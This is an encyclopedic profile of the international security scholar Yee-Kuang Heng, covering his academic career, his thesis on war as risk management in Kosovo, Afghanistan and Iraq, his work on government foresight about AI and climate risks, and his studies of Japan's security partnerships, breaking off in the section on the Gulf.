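# Yee-Kuang Heng: career, works and views on risk, security and artificial intelligence

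## Education, academic posts and the route to technology risks

Yee-Kuang Heng, a scholar of international relations from Singapore, is Professor of International Security at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy. Heng has written on three main subjects. The earliest is war and risk, beginning with a doctoral thesis that treated some recent Western wars as attempts to reduce future dangers. The second is Asian security, above all Japan's military cooperation with Britain and other partners. The most recent, and the first to include AI, is how governments prepare for uncertain dangers. Heng trained in history and international relations, not computing, and has treated AI as one of several dangers, usually alongside climate change, that officials must plan for before anyone knows what form they will take.

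### Degrees and posts

Heng took a BSc and a doctorate at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). *Yee Kuang HENG*, an entry in researchmap, Japan's national database of researchers, dates the first-class BSc in International Relations and History to July 1999 and the doctorate to March 2004. According to the University of Tokyo's staff profile, *Professor HENG, Yee Kuang*, Heng was an intern at two London defence institutes, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in 1999 and the Royal United Services Institute in 2000, and taught at the LSE as a graduate assistant in 2002–2003. A British government award for overseas research students and an LSE studentship funded the doctorate. The examiners, Christopher Coker, Michael Clarke and Colin McInnes, passed the thesis, "War as Risk Management", without revisions. Heng published a book with the same title in 2006.

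Heng's first lectureship was in political science at Trinity College Dublin, from 2004 to 2007. Heng then moved to the University of St Andrews in Scotland as Lecturer in International Relations (2007–2011) and held a research fellowship at its Centre for the Study of Terrorism and Political Violence. In 2008 Heng received grants from the British Academy, the Carnegie Trust for the Universities of Scotland and Control Risks, a London security consultancy. In 2010 Heng was a visiting scholar at Waseda University in Tokyo and won a grant from the Great Britain Sasakawa Foundation, which supports ties between Britain and Japan.

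From 2011 to 2016 Heng was Associate Professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore, and served as its Assistant Dean for Research from 2012 to 2014. The move to the Tokyo professorship came in 2016. Several part-time posts have run beside it:

- guest professor at Keio University in Tokyo, 2017–2020
- adjunct professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School, 2018–2019
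- guest lecturer at the United Nations University in Tokyo, 2018–2022
- expert affiliate of the Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk, since 2019
- associate of LSE IDEAS, the LSE's foreign policy think tank, since 2023.

Heng still holds the 2016 post. The University of Tokyo's interview with Heng, *International Security, Joint Military Exercises, and Scenario Planning*, gives the same position and mentions Takaichi Sanae as prime minister, so it dates from October 2025 or later. Heng also directs the Security Studies Unit at the university's Institute for Future Initiatives, a research centre that has published some of Heng's work on technology. Heng's courses for the 2025 academic year include "New Dimensions of Security in the Risk Age", which the university offers under both science and technology policy and international security. Much of Heng's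 other teaching has been for officials, including staff of Singapore's National Security Secretariat, Brunei's defence ministry and Japan's National Personnel Authority.

### Risk, threat and foresight

In security studies, a threat is a present danger from an identifiable opponent who has the intent and capability to do harm. A risk is a possible future harm, which analysts judge by its likelihood and consequences. If an army masses on a border and its government announces that it will invade, the country on the other side faces a threat. It can count the tanks, read the speeches and try to deter the attack. If a distant state is collapsing and might shelter terrorists in ten years, the country faces a risk. Nobody can yet identify the attackers or say whether there will be any, so the country can only judge how probable an attack is, how bad it would be and how much it should do now to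 make one less likely.

The second way of thinking applies easily to technology, because a failing power grid or a badly designed AI system can do great damage without any enemy being involved. An enemy may also exploit either one, so both ways of thinking can apply to the same technology.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Heng was a visitor in 2022, uses a similar definition. In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's set of interviews with the centre's researchers, CSER's then executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, began the definition with "a risk or a threat that might wipe out humanity". His wording suggests that specialists do not always distinguish "risk" from "threat". CSER's remit is somewhat wider than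 extinction and also includes risks of "civilisational collapse", according to its conference booklet *CCCR 2022* (2022).

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm worldwide, which need not end humanity. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Heng (2023) uses both this term and "existential risk" in *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy*, a working paper on the British and Singaporean governments. The paper's examples of global catastrophic risks come from a team at Britain's environment ministry that works on ecological collapse and rogue geo-engineering, meaning unauthorised attempts to alter the climate. Heng links "existential risk" to AI and biotechnology, and notes that the phrase has now entered reports written for the United Nations.

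Foresight is organised work on several possible futures, which governments use to inform present decisions. *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from the British Government Office for Science, recommends it as a regular part of planning. In scenario planning, a common method, officials write several plausible futures and rehearse how they would cope in each. Heng said the exercise "does not attempt to predict the future". His example in the University of Tokyo interview is a sudden political crisis that halts exports of a critical commodity. An economic forecaster extrapolates from past data and may treat such a halt as an outside shock to the model. A scenario planner deliberately includes it because it would be catastrophic for the country, even if it seems unlikely.

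### From security to technology

Heng's move towards technology began in a research group that Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of public administration at the same Tokyo school, had already assembled. Shiroyama led a project on risk and security from April 2015 to March 2017. Safety specialists had long measured, compared and ranked dangers. In the first-year report, *「リスク・アプローチ」のセキュリティ領域への適用*, Shiroyama explained that the project would try these methods on security, where officials tended to handle each danger separately, and examine which aspects of security were hard to treat this way.

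Heng had a modest part in the project. The first-year report names five co-investigators, who share formal responsibility for a Japanese grant, and Heng, then still in Singapore, is not among them. The final report, *Application of "Risk Approach" to Security Sector* (Shiroyama, 2018), lists Heng in the lesser role of research collaborator, along with a researcher from the defence ministry's institute and scholars of public health and other fields.

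The group compared natural disasters, cyberspace and outer space, public health and energy, but not AI. It described each danger as a loop of hazard, medium and consequence. In an epidemic, for example, the virus would be the hazard, travel and contact between people the medium, and deaths and closed businesses the consequence. The cases differed in the type of hazard or threat, whether something inside the medium amplified the harm, and how fast the harm moved. The group therefore focused its advice on the medium and the aftermath more than on any enemy. It recommended keeping spare capacity, being able to cut or limit connections, and planning flexibly for the period after a shock. Heng gave a talk from the project on tools for assessing interconnected risks at the Society for Risk Analysis meeting in San Diego in December 2016.

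Shiroyama's next project, which ran from April 2018 to March 2022, studied the international governance of new information technology, including AI, and new biotechnology, such as genome editing. Its final report, *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology* (Shiroyama, 2023), gave three reasons why older forms of state regulation were struggling. The technologies were developing very quickly. Private companies, and even members of the public, were now developing them alongside public bodies. And the possible harms had spread beyond health and safety to the environment, security and people's ability to make their own decisions.

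This time Heng was one of six co-investigators. Four of the others, Makiko Matsuo, Taketoshi Taniguchi, Yuichiro Nagai and Atsuo Kishimoto, had been co-investigators on the earlier project, so Heng started working on AI mostly with people who already worked on risk. The sixth, Arisa Ema, studies AI and society. The project had one group on information technology, one on biotechnology and a third that coordinated and compared. Shiroyama lists the groups' members by discipline, not by name. Specialists in international politics and security, Heng's field, were in both the information technology group and the coordinating group.

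The researchers' publications show the division of labour more clearly. Ema and Shiroyama wrote the main studies of AI governance in Japan, and the project also produced a "risk chain model", a framework for identifying the risks of a particular AI service. Heng's main contribution was the 2023 working paper on how officials learn to think about the future. It was one of four papers that closed the project, and it came late partly because of the pandemic. Shiroyama recorded in the report for fiscal 2020 that the team had to postpone interviews at the Centre for Strategic Futures, the Singapore government's foresight unit, until fiscal 2022.

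Heng's own AI work appears to have begun in 2019. Shiroyama's report for fiscal 2018 describes project research on AI-aided disinformation in Europe and the Middle East, but the publications and talks it lists for Heng that year concern military intervention, terrorism, American forces in Asia, and diplomacy, and none has AI in its title. The first AI titles appear in 2019 in *Heng Yee Kuang*, the Japanese National Institute of Informatics' record of his work from state-funded projects. The record runs to 2023 and includes eight talks with AI in their titles.

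| Year | Event | Title of Heng's talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | International Institute of Administrative Sciences–Lien conference | Managing security risks of AI |
| 2019 | Tokyo Forum / Five University Conference | Geopolitical Competition and AI |
| 2019 | Copenhagen–Tokyo workshop on international relations | AI and Climate Change in National Risk Assessment Exercises |
| 2020 | Monash University, Sustainable Development Institute | National Risk Assessment Exercises and Existential Risks of Climate Change and AI |
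| 2020 | Workshop on governing emerging technology risks | Managing the Security Implications of AI and disinformation |
| 2020 | British International Studies Association | Studying AI in IR: standard trope or expanding intellectual horizons? |
| 2021 | Workshop on governance of emerging technology | Cross-governance mechanisms for emerging technologies: AI in the UK and Singapore |
| 2022 | Society for Risk Analysis–Europe | Identifying good practices in capacity-building for futures literacy: climate change and AI risks |

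The titles of the talks show when Heng was interested in a subject, but not what he argued. At least seven of the eight talks came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI an everyday political subject. The eight are among 36 talks by Heng that the institute records, some of them entered twice. Many of the others are about Japan's military exercises, the Gulf or climate change.

Some of the money for this work came from outside Shiroyama's grants. The institute credits the 2019 Copenhagen–Tokyo talk to a project on climate change and water, which the Tokyo political scientist Kiichi Fujiwara led in fiscal 2019–2021. Heng's working paper acknowledges that project's grant as well as Shiroyama's. A fourth Japanese grant, for fiscal 2021–2024, concerned freedom of navigation at sea. Heng took part in all four projects but was not the principal investigator of any.

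Heng then spent a sabbatical from September to December 2022 as a visiting researcher at CSER in Cambridge, and interviewed people in Britain who work on foresight. The working paper drew on these interviews. CSER held a closed workshop on global catastrophic risk and science policy on 10 October 2022, probably the one at which Heng spoke about training officials to think about such risks. Heng, Clarissa Rios Rojas and others published a report on the same subject in 2023. Shiroyama also spoke at CSER in 2022, and Shiroyama's last annual report lists Cambridge as a partner in the technology project. Heng is now the Tokyo school's liaison for research with Cambridge.

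In its short profile *Yee Kuang Heng*, CSER describes Heng's subjects as national risk assessment, in which a government regularly lists and ranks the dangers its country faces, and the teaching of futures literacy, the skill of imagining different futures and using them to question present assumptions. It adds that Heng works "particularly on climate change and AI risks". The working paper came out in March 2023, and a peer-reviewed article on the same two governments followed in the *European Journal of International Security* in December 2024.

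## War, terrorism and cities as problems of risk management

Twenty years before the papers on foresight, Heng was already writing about governments that act on dangers which may never arrive, in this case with military force. *War as Risk Management* (Heng, 2003), the doctoral thesis, started from what was odd about recent American and British wars. The campaigns over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq between 1998 and 2003 produced no surrender ceremonies, and neither country was fighting for its survival. While NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the British defence secretary, George Robertson, insisted that it was not a war. Realists, who explain conflict by power and national interest, offered little help in understanding these campaigns. Henry Kissinger opposed the war over Kosovo, Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer criticised the one in Iraq, and Mearsheimer admitted that realism had little to say about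 transnational terrorists.

### The argument

Heng took an explanation from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose thesis of the risk society holds that modern societies are increasingly occupied with dangers they themselves produce, such as nuclear accidents. In Beck's account, as industrial society becomes a risk society, its arguments shift from how to share out goods to how to avoid and share out harms, and its ideal shifts from equality to safety. The worst of these dangers cross borders, and private insurers cannot cover them, so a government cannot simply wait and compensate the victims.

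In Beck's theory, the typical danger is a by-product of a society's own industry. Heng adapted the theory to the dangers that worried the American and British governments, which were imposed by other people, such as ethnic cleansing and terrorism. Heng called these "systemic" risks. The end of the Cold War had removed the superpowers' restraints on local conflicts, and globalisation had given those conflicts new ways to spread.

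Heng drew on criminology to explain what governments do next. Many criminologists thought that the authorities were putting less effort into reforming offenders and more into reducing opportunities for crime. For example, a council that fits better locks and street lights may reduce burglary without reforming burglars, but it will have to keep maintaining the lights. Heng expected the new wars to have similarly modest aims and no clear end.

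The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, dealt with the problem of proof. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to war, the principle lets a government attack before it can prove that the danger is real, and sometimes the government will be wrong. Heng distinguished false negatives, such as asbestos, which people thought harmless until there was evidence of harm, from false positives, where the precaution proves unnecessary.

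From these sources Heng drew up questions to ask of each war:

- Did leaders argue from the likelihood and consequences of harm, more than from an enemy's intent and capability?
- Did they act early, on incomplete proof?
- Did they keep the danger under constant surveillance?
- Did they try to limit an opponent's opportunities, and put justice and reconstruction second?
- Did they count the absence of harm as success, and accept that the work would not finish?

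Heng added that action can create new dangers, which Beck called the "boomerang effect". His argument covered only wars in which force could feasibly reduce the danger. He did not argue that the wars were right or that leaders had consciously chosen to manage risks.

### Kosovo and Afghanistan

In Kosovo the risk was that Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians would drive refugees into Albania and Macedonia, destabilise the region and perhaps set Greece against Turkey, both NATO members. Yugoslavia was no military threat to the alliance, whose members had 35 times its armed forces and 696 times its wealth. When the bombing began in March 1999, Bill Clinton defended it by saying that the dangers of acting were "clearly outweighed by the risks of failing to act". Tony Blair made almost the same argument.

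The way the war ended also fits the view of war as risk management. NATO secured a Serbian withdrawal but left Slobodan Milošević in power, did not settle who would have sovereignty over Kosovo, and stayed on to protect it. Two of the measures NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, used to judge the campaign concerned preventing bad outcomes, such as the loss of aircraft.

Heng also saw signs of a false positive. American officials had spoken of 100,000 dead, but by August 2000 the war crimes tribunal had put the figure below 3,000. A NATO spokesman replied that the alliance would rather be criticized for overestimating the deaths than for failing to pre-empt them. But the tribunal was counting only bodies recovered so far, so its figure was a minimum and is weak evidence that NATO overreacted.

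Timing is a harder problem, because about 2,000 people had died and more than 260,000 had been displaced within Kosovo before the bombing began. Heng answered that NATO reacted "in a 'proactive' fashion" because it wanted to prevent something worse. That makes the test very easy to pass, since almost any government that responds to violence also hopes to prevent more of it. The bombing also had a boomerang effect. Serbian forces stepped up the expulsions, and NATO had to feed and shelter 850,000 people.

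In Afghanistan the risk was another attack by al-Qaeda from a collapsed state. *Unravelling the 'War' on Terrorism* (Heng, 2002), an early version of the thesis chapter, compared the campaign to the "wars" on drugs and crime, which also have no visible end. In August 1998 Clinton had already fired cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan after the bombing of two American embassies, and a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, said the purpose was to prevent further attacks, not to retaliate. After the invasion of 2001, officials talked more about disrupting and denying than about winning. By mid-2003 the United States was spending $10 billion a year on its troops there, and had spent less than $1 billion on reconstruction since 2001.

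Yet al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people and declared its intentions. Heng conceded that this made it an immediate threat, but he kept the language of risk because officials could not count its members or weapons and were planning around scenarios. He also noted that the Bush administration's failure to catch Osama bin Laden gave it a practical reason to play down the importance of capturing him. Overthrowing the Taliban also went well beyond limiting an opponent's opportunities.

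### Iraq

The danger in Iraq was that Saddam Hussein might have chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and might use them or give them to terrorists. During the 1990s the Americans and British handled this danger in a way that closely fits Heng's theory. United Nations inspectors searched for weapons, aircraft patrolled no-fly zones, and in December 1998 the two countries bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Saddam stayed in power throughout. Heng pointed out that people who protested in 2003 about the missing "smoking gun" had forgotten similar protests over Desert Fox.

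The attacks of September 2001 made this arrangement look inadequate. Officials began looking for the next disaster, and Iraq stood out. Heng's article *The 'Transformation of War' Debate* (2006) groups the invasion of Iraq with the Kosovo war, because in both cases very different American administrations acted early against dangers that were only probable. George W. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, promised "zero tolerance" of Iraq, a phrase from policing.

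The Iraq chapter of Heng's 2006 book *War as Risk Management* is titled "Textbook Risk Management or Flawed Strategy?" The tests from the thesis can be used to argue for either answer.

Of the three wars, Iraq was justified most purely as a response to risk. People were already dying in Kosovo, and al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States before the war in Afghanistan. Iraq had done nothing comparable in the months before the invasion, so the case for war rested on what it might do. Precaution also shifted the burden of proof from Saddam's accusers to Saddam, who had to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction.

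The invasion of Iraq did much worse as strategy. By August 2003, five months after it began, Heng was listing it as a false positive alongside the Y2K bug, the date fault that programmers feared would crash computers in January 2000. American-led inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Heng had also warned that a government using the precautionary principle must weigh the indirect harm of acting as well as the risk of doing nothing. Walt and Mearsheimer had predicted some of that harm, saying that the war would distract from the hunt for al-Qaeda and destabilize the region.

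The invaders also abandoned the modest aims of risk management. Inspections and patrols had restricted what Saddam could do, much as locks and lights restrict a burglar. The invaders instead tried to eliminate the problem by removing him, disbanding his army and building a democracy. The insurgency that followed, from which Islamic State later grew, was a boomerang effect on a far larger scale than in Kosovo.

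Iraq therefore supports Heng's account of how leaders argue for war much better than his account of how they fight it. It also exposes a weakness in the precautionary principle. Uncertainty about the weapons could justify either more inspections or a full invasion, and the principle alone gives no way to choose between them.

### Rasmussen and Coker

Two other scholars developed similar ideas. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a Danish political scientist, had applied Beck's work to NATO in 2001 and later wrote *The Risk Society at War*. Christopher Coker, who supervised Heng's thesis, published *War in an Age of Risk* in 2009.

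Heng and Rasmussen disagreed about where dangers come from. Rasmussen held that in a risk society they often result from one's own actions, and he studied how NATO had come to define them. Heng thought this too narrow and was more interested in what governments did about dangers that others had imposed on them.

Rasmussen's *The Risk Society at War* also has a broader scope. It deals with technology and doctrine as well as particular wars, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly by Gilles Van Nederveen, a retired American air force officer. Van Nederveen read the book as a warning that Western bureaucracies have turned war into a calculation of risk, while their enemies see it as an opportunity, and that the West must somehow stop treating war this way. In his thesis, Heng describes the Western approach but does not tell governments to abandon it.

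Coker's approach is more philosophical. A summary of his account of war as risk management in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi stresses the idea that history moves in cycles and that the present age is suited to limited war. It also notes the paradox that wars have become slower and longer even though information moves faster. A claim about a whole age is harder to test than Heng's, which evidence from a single campaign can contradict.

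### Two objections

The first objection is that "risk" merely relabels ordinary threats and interests. Heng's own evidence gives this considerable support. The Pentagon justified the Kosovo campaign by citing regional stability and NATO's credibility, which are familiar interests. Heng admitted that Blair's warnings of unrest spreading across the Balkans sounded like the old domino theory, in which one country after another would fall to communism. He also explained that Iraq was "manageable" in a way that North Korea, with its stronger forces, was not. If states attack the dangers their forces can handle rather than the largest ones, military power still explains much of what they do.

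Heng's best reply is that leading realists saw no vital interest in Kosovo, so interest in their sense cannot explain why NATO fought. This is a fair point against realism, but it does not show that concern about risk caused the war. Much of the evidence consists of speeches and official documents, and a leader who wants a war for other reasons has an incentive to talk about the risks of inaction. Heng set hidden motives aside as too difficult to verify, and allowed that managing risk might be one reason among several. This more modest thesis is easier to defend, but it describes a pattern in recent wars more than it explains them.

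*Winging it*, a study of British defence procurement that cites Heng's book, is more critical of the language of risk. It describes Western states as going to war "supposedly" to manage risks, and treats risk management as a form of power that turns military personnel into economic workers, with grave human consequences. On this view, a scholar who explains a war in terms of risk may also make the war seem more reasonable than it was.

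The second objection is that nobody can show that a war justified by the harm it prevents has failed. In November 2001 the American attorney general, John Ashcroft, claimed victory in the opening battle against terrorism because two periods of high alert had passed without an attack. In September 2002 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that troops were finding few Taliban because the campaign had succeeded. If they had found many, he could have used that to justify continuing the campaign. Heng acknowledged that a quiet period may mean only that terrorists are taking longer to prepare. The Y2K bug raises the same difficulty. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000, so the uneventful New Year may mean that the danger was small or that the repairs worked.

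This objection is stronger against the politicians than against Heng. Heng claimed that the wars followed a certain pattern, and evidence can contradict that claim. Heng had predicted that the intervening powers would do only the minimum of rebuilding in Kosovo, but they did more, and Heng recorded that the prediction had failed. The politicians' claim to have prevented harm is harder to check, though investigators can sometimes establish whether the feared danger existed and what new dangers the war created. In Iraq, the feared danger did not exist and the invasion created new ones. Nobody can know how far the violence in Kosovo would have spread without NATO's intervention.

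Heng returned to the thesis in a 2018 article for *Contemporary Security Policy*, which argues that ideas of risk management were still shaping campaigns in Libya and Syria, against Islamic State, and against terrorists in Niger, Yemen and Somalia. Heng pointed to politicians' language, their continuing reliance on air power and their managerial way of running operations. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the pattern was confined to the Bush and Blair years. It also helps a little with the first objection, because air strikes are actions and not just words, although a realist would expect states to use cheap, distant force wherever their interests are small. It does not help with the second, because repeating a kind of campaign does not show that it prevents anything.

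Heng also considered the shift of attention from terrorism to great-power competition. That shift may narrow the theory's reach. Analysts can count a rival great power's forces and study its aims, so the older language of threat suits such a rival better.

### From wars to regulation and cities

The thesis dealt only with military force, though Heng recognised that diplomacy and development aid could reduce the same dangers. *Risk, Global Governance and Security* (2009), which Heng wrote with Kenneth McDonagh, turned to less visible counter-terrorism measures, including international rules against terrorist financing. Banks that check transfers for signs of terrorist money do much the same open-ended monitoring as surveillance aircraft. Heng has continued to write about terrorism. KAKEN, the National Institute of Informatics' database, lists a 2019 chapter with Chiyuki Aoi on Japan's response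 to terrorism and a 2023 chapter on Singapore's Total Defence, a policy that involves civilians in protecting the country.

*Managing Global Risks in the Urban Age* (2016) applied the approach to Singapore as a global city. Singapore's economy depends on its port, airport and banks, but these connections can also bring in an epidemic or a financial crisis. It therefore has to keep them open and monitor what comes through them. The criticism that "risk" is just another word for "threat" is much weaker here, because a virus or a banking panic has no hostile intent to assess.

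## Japan's security partnerships in Asia, Europe and the Gulf

In much of his work since moving to Tokyo in 2016, Heng has examined what Japan gains from security partners that have not promised to defend it. The United States is Japan's only formal ally, but over the past decade or so Japan has also trained with British, French, German and Indian forces, signed a growing number of defence agreements and sent its ships further from home.

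### Britain and mutual reassurance

In 2016 Royal Air Force Typhoons became the first non-American forces to exercise in Japanese airspace. Two years later, reconnaissance troops from the British Army's Honourable Artillery Company became the first non-American forces to exercise on Japanese soil. The aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and its escorts followed in 2021, as Heng recounts in *Shaping the Indo-Pacific* (2021), a paper for LSE IDEAS.

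In a 2021 article for Defence Studies, Heng argued that Britain and Japan held military exercises together for "mutual strategic reassurance", in which each government identifies what worries the other and tries to ease that worry through high-level diplomacy and by adjusting where it sends its forces. He found that the usual reasons for joint training, a binding treaty or the wish to deter a common enemy, did not explain the exercises. Britain feared losing its global standing after Brexit, while Japan feared threats in its region, above all from China and North Korea. A British deployment to Japan eased both worries because it made Britain look like a global power and showed Japan that it had friends besides the Americans. The Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro appealed to the British concern in 2017, when he welcomed Britain's return to the area "east of the Suez Canal".

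Heng based the argument on interviews with British and Japanese officials, including Japanese naval officers, and on an analysis of official language. These sources are good evidence of what the two governments meant to do but weaker evidence that anyone felt safer, since officials who arrange exercises have an interest in calling them a success. Brexit is also limited as an explanation, because the two countries were issuing joint statements on maritime security before the referendum. The EUI policy brief *UK-Japan Strategic Convergence Post-Brexit* cites statements on maritime law and freedom of navigation in 2012 and on defending the high seas in 2014.

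Heng thought the exercises showed political commitment but added little to Japan's defences. Britain had given Japan no security guarantee, and talk of reviving the Anglo-Japanese Alliance of 1902 was "premature". The two patrol vessels that Britain assigned to the region were better suited to work against smuggling and illegal fishing than to a war with China. HMS Diamond, one of the carrier's destroyers, had to leave the group for repairs, and in July 2021 only one ship of its class was operational.

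A guest commentary for RUSI, the London defence institute, goes further than Heng, suggesting that the agreements between Britain and Japan, taken together, may already meet the definition of an alliance. It points out that mutual defence clauses are uncommon in such agreements and ambiguous where they exist, which weakens the argument that the two countries cannot be allies without one. RUSI's *Can the UK–Japan Relationship Stay on Course?* notes that Japanese media already use the term "quasi alliance", but reports doubts about whether the momentum will last.

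Britain's security partnership with Japan has lasted so far. In 2025 the UK Government announced a second carrier visit, by HMS Prince of Wales, and said that the joint venture for the fighter aircraft Britain is developing with Japan and Italy would have its headquarters in Britain. A fighter programme ties governments together for decades and costs far more to abandon than a port visit, but it does not oblige Britain to fight for Japan.

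### Shaping the region

In June 2021 Kishi Nobuo became the first Japanese defence minister to address the European Parliament's defence subcommittee, and urged EU members to "visibly increase their military presence" in the Indo-Pacific. Heng calls the result the "Europeanisation" of the region. French soldiers held their first ground exercises in Japan that year, and Germany sent a frigate to the Indo-Pacific for the first time in nearly two decades.

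To explain the lobbying, Heng borrowed the idea of "milieu goals" from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. A state pursues a milieu goal when it tries to improve the conditions around it, such as the rules that keep sea lanes open, and other states can share the benefit. Japan's 2013 National Security Strategy aimed to improve the regional environment and to "prevent the emergence of" (Heng's italics) direct threats. This is the same preventive thinking that Heng had found in Western wars, but here the means are diplomacy, trade and joint training.

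A simpler explanation is that Japan is gathering partners against China. The head of the French navy, Pierre Vandier, said openly that a landing exercise with Japan carried "a message aimed at China". A Japanese colonel, Masashi Hiraki, spoke only of contributing to peace and stability. Heng took the difference seriously and noted that Japan describes its "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" policy as open to any country that follows its principles. But a government trying to balance against China without provoking it would also speak politely, so Japan's language cannot show which explanation is right. Trade is better evidence for Heng's view. Japan rescued the Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States left it, and in a 2021 survey Japanese firms still named China as their top target for expansion.

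The European partners also sent mixed signals. Boris Johnson wanted the British carrier's voyage to be "confident but not confrontational", while Germany planned for its frigate to stop in Shanghai. Heng and Chiyuki Aoi wrote about communication between states in another 2021 publication listed by KAKEN, *Regional Communicative Dynamics and International Relations in the Asia-Pacific*, for the journal Asian Perspective.

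### Agreements and exercises since 2023

Heng's later articles look more closely at the instruments Japan uses. Japan has responded to a dangerous neighbourhood with many defence cooperation agreements and no new alliances, but nobody had a systematic way to judge whether the agreements worked. *Evaluating Japan's Defense Cooperation Agreements*, a co-authored article that appeared online in 2023 in International Relations of the Asia-Pacific, proposes a set of performance indicators and applies them to Japan's relations with Australia and Britain.

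In August 2025, Australia chose a Japanese frigate, Mitsubishi's Mogami class, as its new general-purpose warship. GMF's *Looking to Each Other* describes the sale as the first of its kind for both countries, but also traces their growing cooperation back to the early 2000s. Agreements may therefore reflect an existing friendship as much as they create a new one.

Heng sees Japan's partnerships in Europe and Australia as supplementing the American alliance, not replacing it, and other commentary is consistent with this view. The Japan Times' *Japan's not hedging Australia security ties* (2019) rejects some observers' idea that such partnerships are insurance in case the United States abandons Japan, because Japan's bases, equipment and supply chains are too closely bound up with American ones for any other country to replace them. The Lowy Institute's *Australia-Japan ties are about shaping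 outcomes, not hedging bets* makes a similar argument, and Heng also uses the verb "shaping". In 2026 the Asia New Zealand Foundation's *Crisis, continuity and change* still called the American alliance Japan's "Plan A".

*Looking under the hood of joint naval exercises*, which Heng co-wrote for The Pacific Review (online in 2024), examines what Japan hopes to gain from training at sea with other countries and what benefits it thinks it gets. *Connecting the Atlantic-Pacific*, a short discussion paper in the Australian Journal of International Affairs (May 2025), covers exercises that bring European forces to the Asia-Pacific, such as Super Garuda Shield, where British troops took part in live firing, and Pitch Black, for which European air forces flew to Australia. It is the latest journal article on his researchmap list, which was updated in August 2025.

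Heng's 2021 article described the British–Japanese exercises as "not quite deterrence or alliance". The 2025 paper credits exercises across regions with more, saying that they can help with deterrence, readiness and access to bases, as well as with softer aims such as building regional order and bringing partners' views of threats closer together. The assessments differ partly because many of the exercises in the later paper include the United States, whose forces make deterrence more credible. The paper also considers practical matters, including law, logistics and which partner takes the initiative.

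A military exercise that reassures a partner may also alarm a rival that is not taking part. Parameshwaran (2026), in a brief on the spread of exercises in Asia, treats them as an outlet for strategic competition and mentions the drills that preceded the Sino-Japanese War of 1937. An account based on what partners tell each other can easily miss this effect on rivals.

### Reputation in South-east Asia

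The American political scientist Joseph Nye defines soft power as the ability to get what one wants by attraction instead of force or payment. Smart power combines soft power with military and economic strength. Heng applied the idea of smart power to South-east Asia in a 2018 handbook chapter on what its title calls Japan's "trouble-shooting approach". In February 2019, Heng and Jonathan McClory, who created a ranking of countries' soft power, published "Japan and ASEAN: Partners for uncertain times", an op-ed about Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in Singapore's Straits Times.

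Imperial Japan occupied much of the region during the Second World War, so Japan's modern navy needs a good reputation before it can do much there. Heng argues that its reputation has improved a great deal. Around 1990 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, reportedly compared giving Japan a security role to offering a liqueur chocolate to a recovering alcoholic. In 2015 his son Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, described Japan as a "cured alcoholic". In a fair example of smart power, Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines became the first foreign head of state to board the Izumo, Japan's largest helicopter carrier, when it called at Subic Bay, and there was little public backlash.

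Heng also cites a 2021 survey that asked South-east Asian elites whom ASEAN should turn to for protection from the uncertainties of American–Chinese rivalry. The EU came first and Japan second, with 39.3 percent. Heng concluded that Japan and the Europeans had considerable room to shape the region together. The survey supports this only in part, because respondents were choosing a trusted partner, and the EU's first place suggests that many of them were not thinking mainly of naval power.

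In *Japan's Middle Power Ambitions and the Weight of History*, Shibata (2026) is much more pessimistic than Heng, arguing that wartime memory leaves Japan with a lasting "legitimacy deficit", which China increasingly exploits. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from looking at how different countries see Japan. Heng's examples are mostly from Singapore and the Philippines, while Shibata is concerned with objections from China and South Korea.

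Japan's growing military strength is the harder test for Heng's argument. According to Chen's *Japan's defence outreach to counter China in the region hits hidden roadblocks* (2026), Japan lifted its ban on exporting lethal weapons in April 2026 and can now sell defence equipment to 17 countries, six of them in ASEAN. Fulcrum's *Japan's Growing Hard-power Profile* warns that South-east Asian governments are under increasing pressure as Japan and China compete. Governments that liked Japan partly because it did not make them take sides may like it less if buying its weapons looks like doing so.

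### The Gulf, between Washington and Tehran

Japan gets about 90 percent of its crude oil from the Middle East, where its ally, the United States, and one of its traditional suppliers, Iran, are enemies. Heng's 2022 article *Japan in the Gulf* and chapter in Sim and Fulton's *Asian Perceptions of Gulf Security* describe Japan's response as hedging. A state that hedges avoids taking sides and keeps good relations with as many powers as it can for as long as it can. Heng treats this as a way to manage risk. If Japan moves too close to the United States, it may lose oil and goodwill in the region, and if it moves too far away, it may weaken the alliance that protects it from China and North Korea. The main rival explanation is bandwagoning, in which a state sides with a stronger power.

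The history begins with the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo on Japan because it had hesitated to criticise Israel. Japanese households began panic-buying toilet paper, and ministers hurried to the region to offer credit and aid. The Arab states recognised Japan as friendly only after its government criticised Israel by name. Japan kept buying Iranian oil after the revolution of 1979, even though the United States had become Iran's enemy.

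Iraq fits less well. Critics had mocked Japan's "checkbook diplomacy" in the 1991 Gulf War, and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Japan sent ground troops to support the American-led stabilisation mission. The scholar Yukiko Miyagi calls this bandwagoning. Heng accepts that it looks like an exception, but points out that Japan was seeking a stake in Iran's Azadegan oilfield at the same time. The Japanese company Inpex reduced that stake two years later for fear of American sanctions and eventually gave it up.

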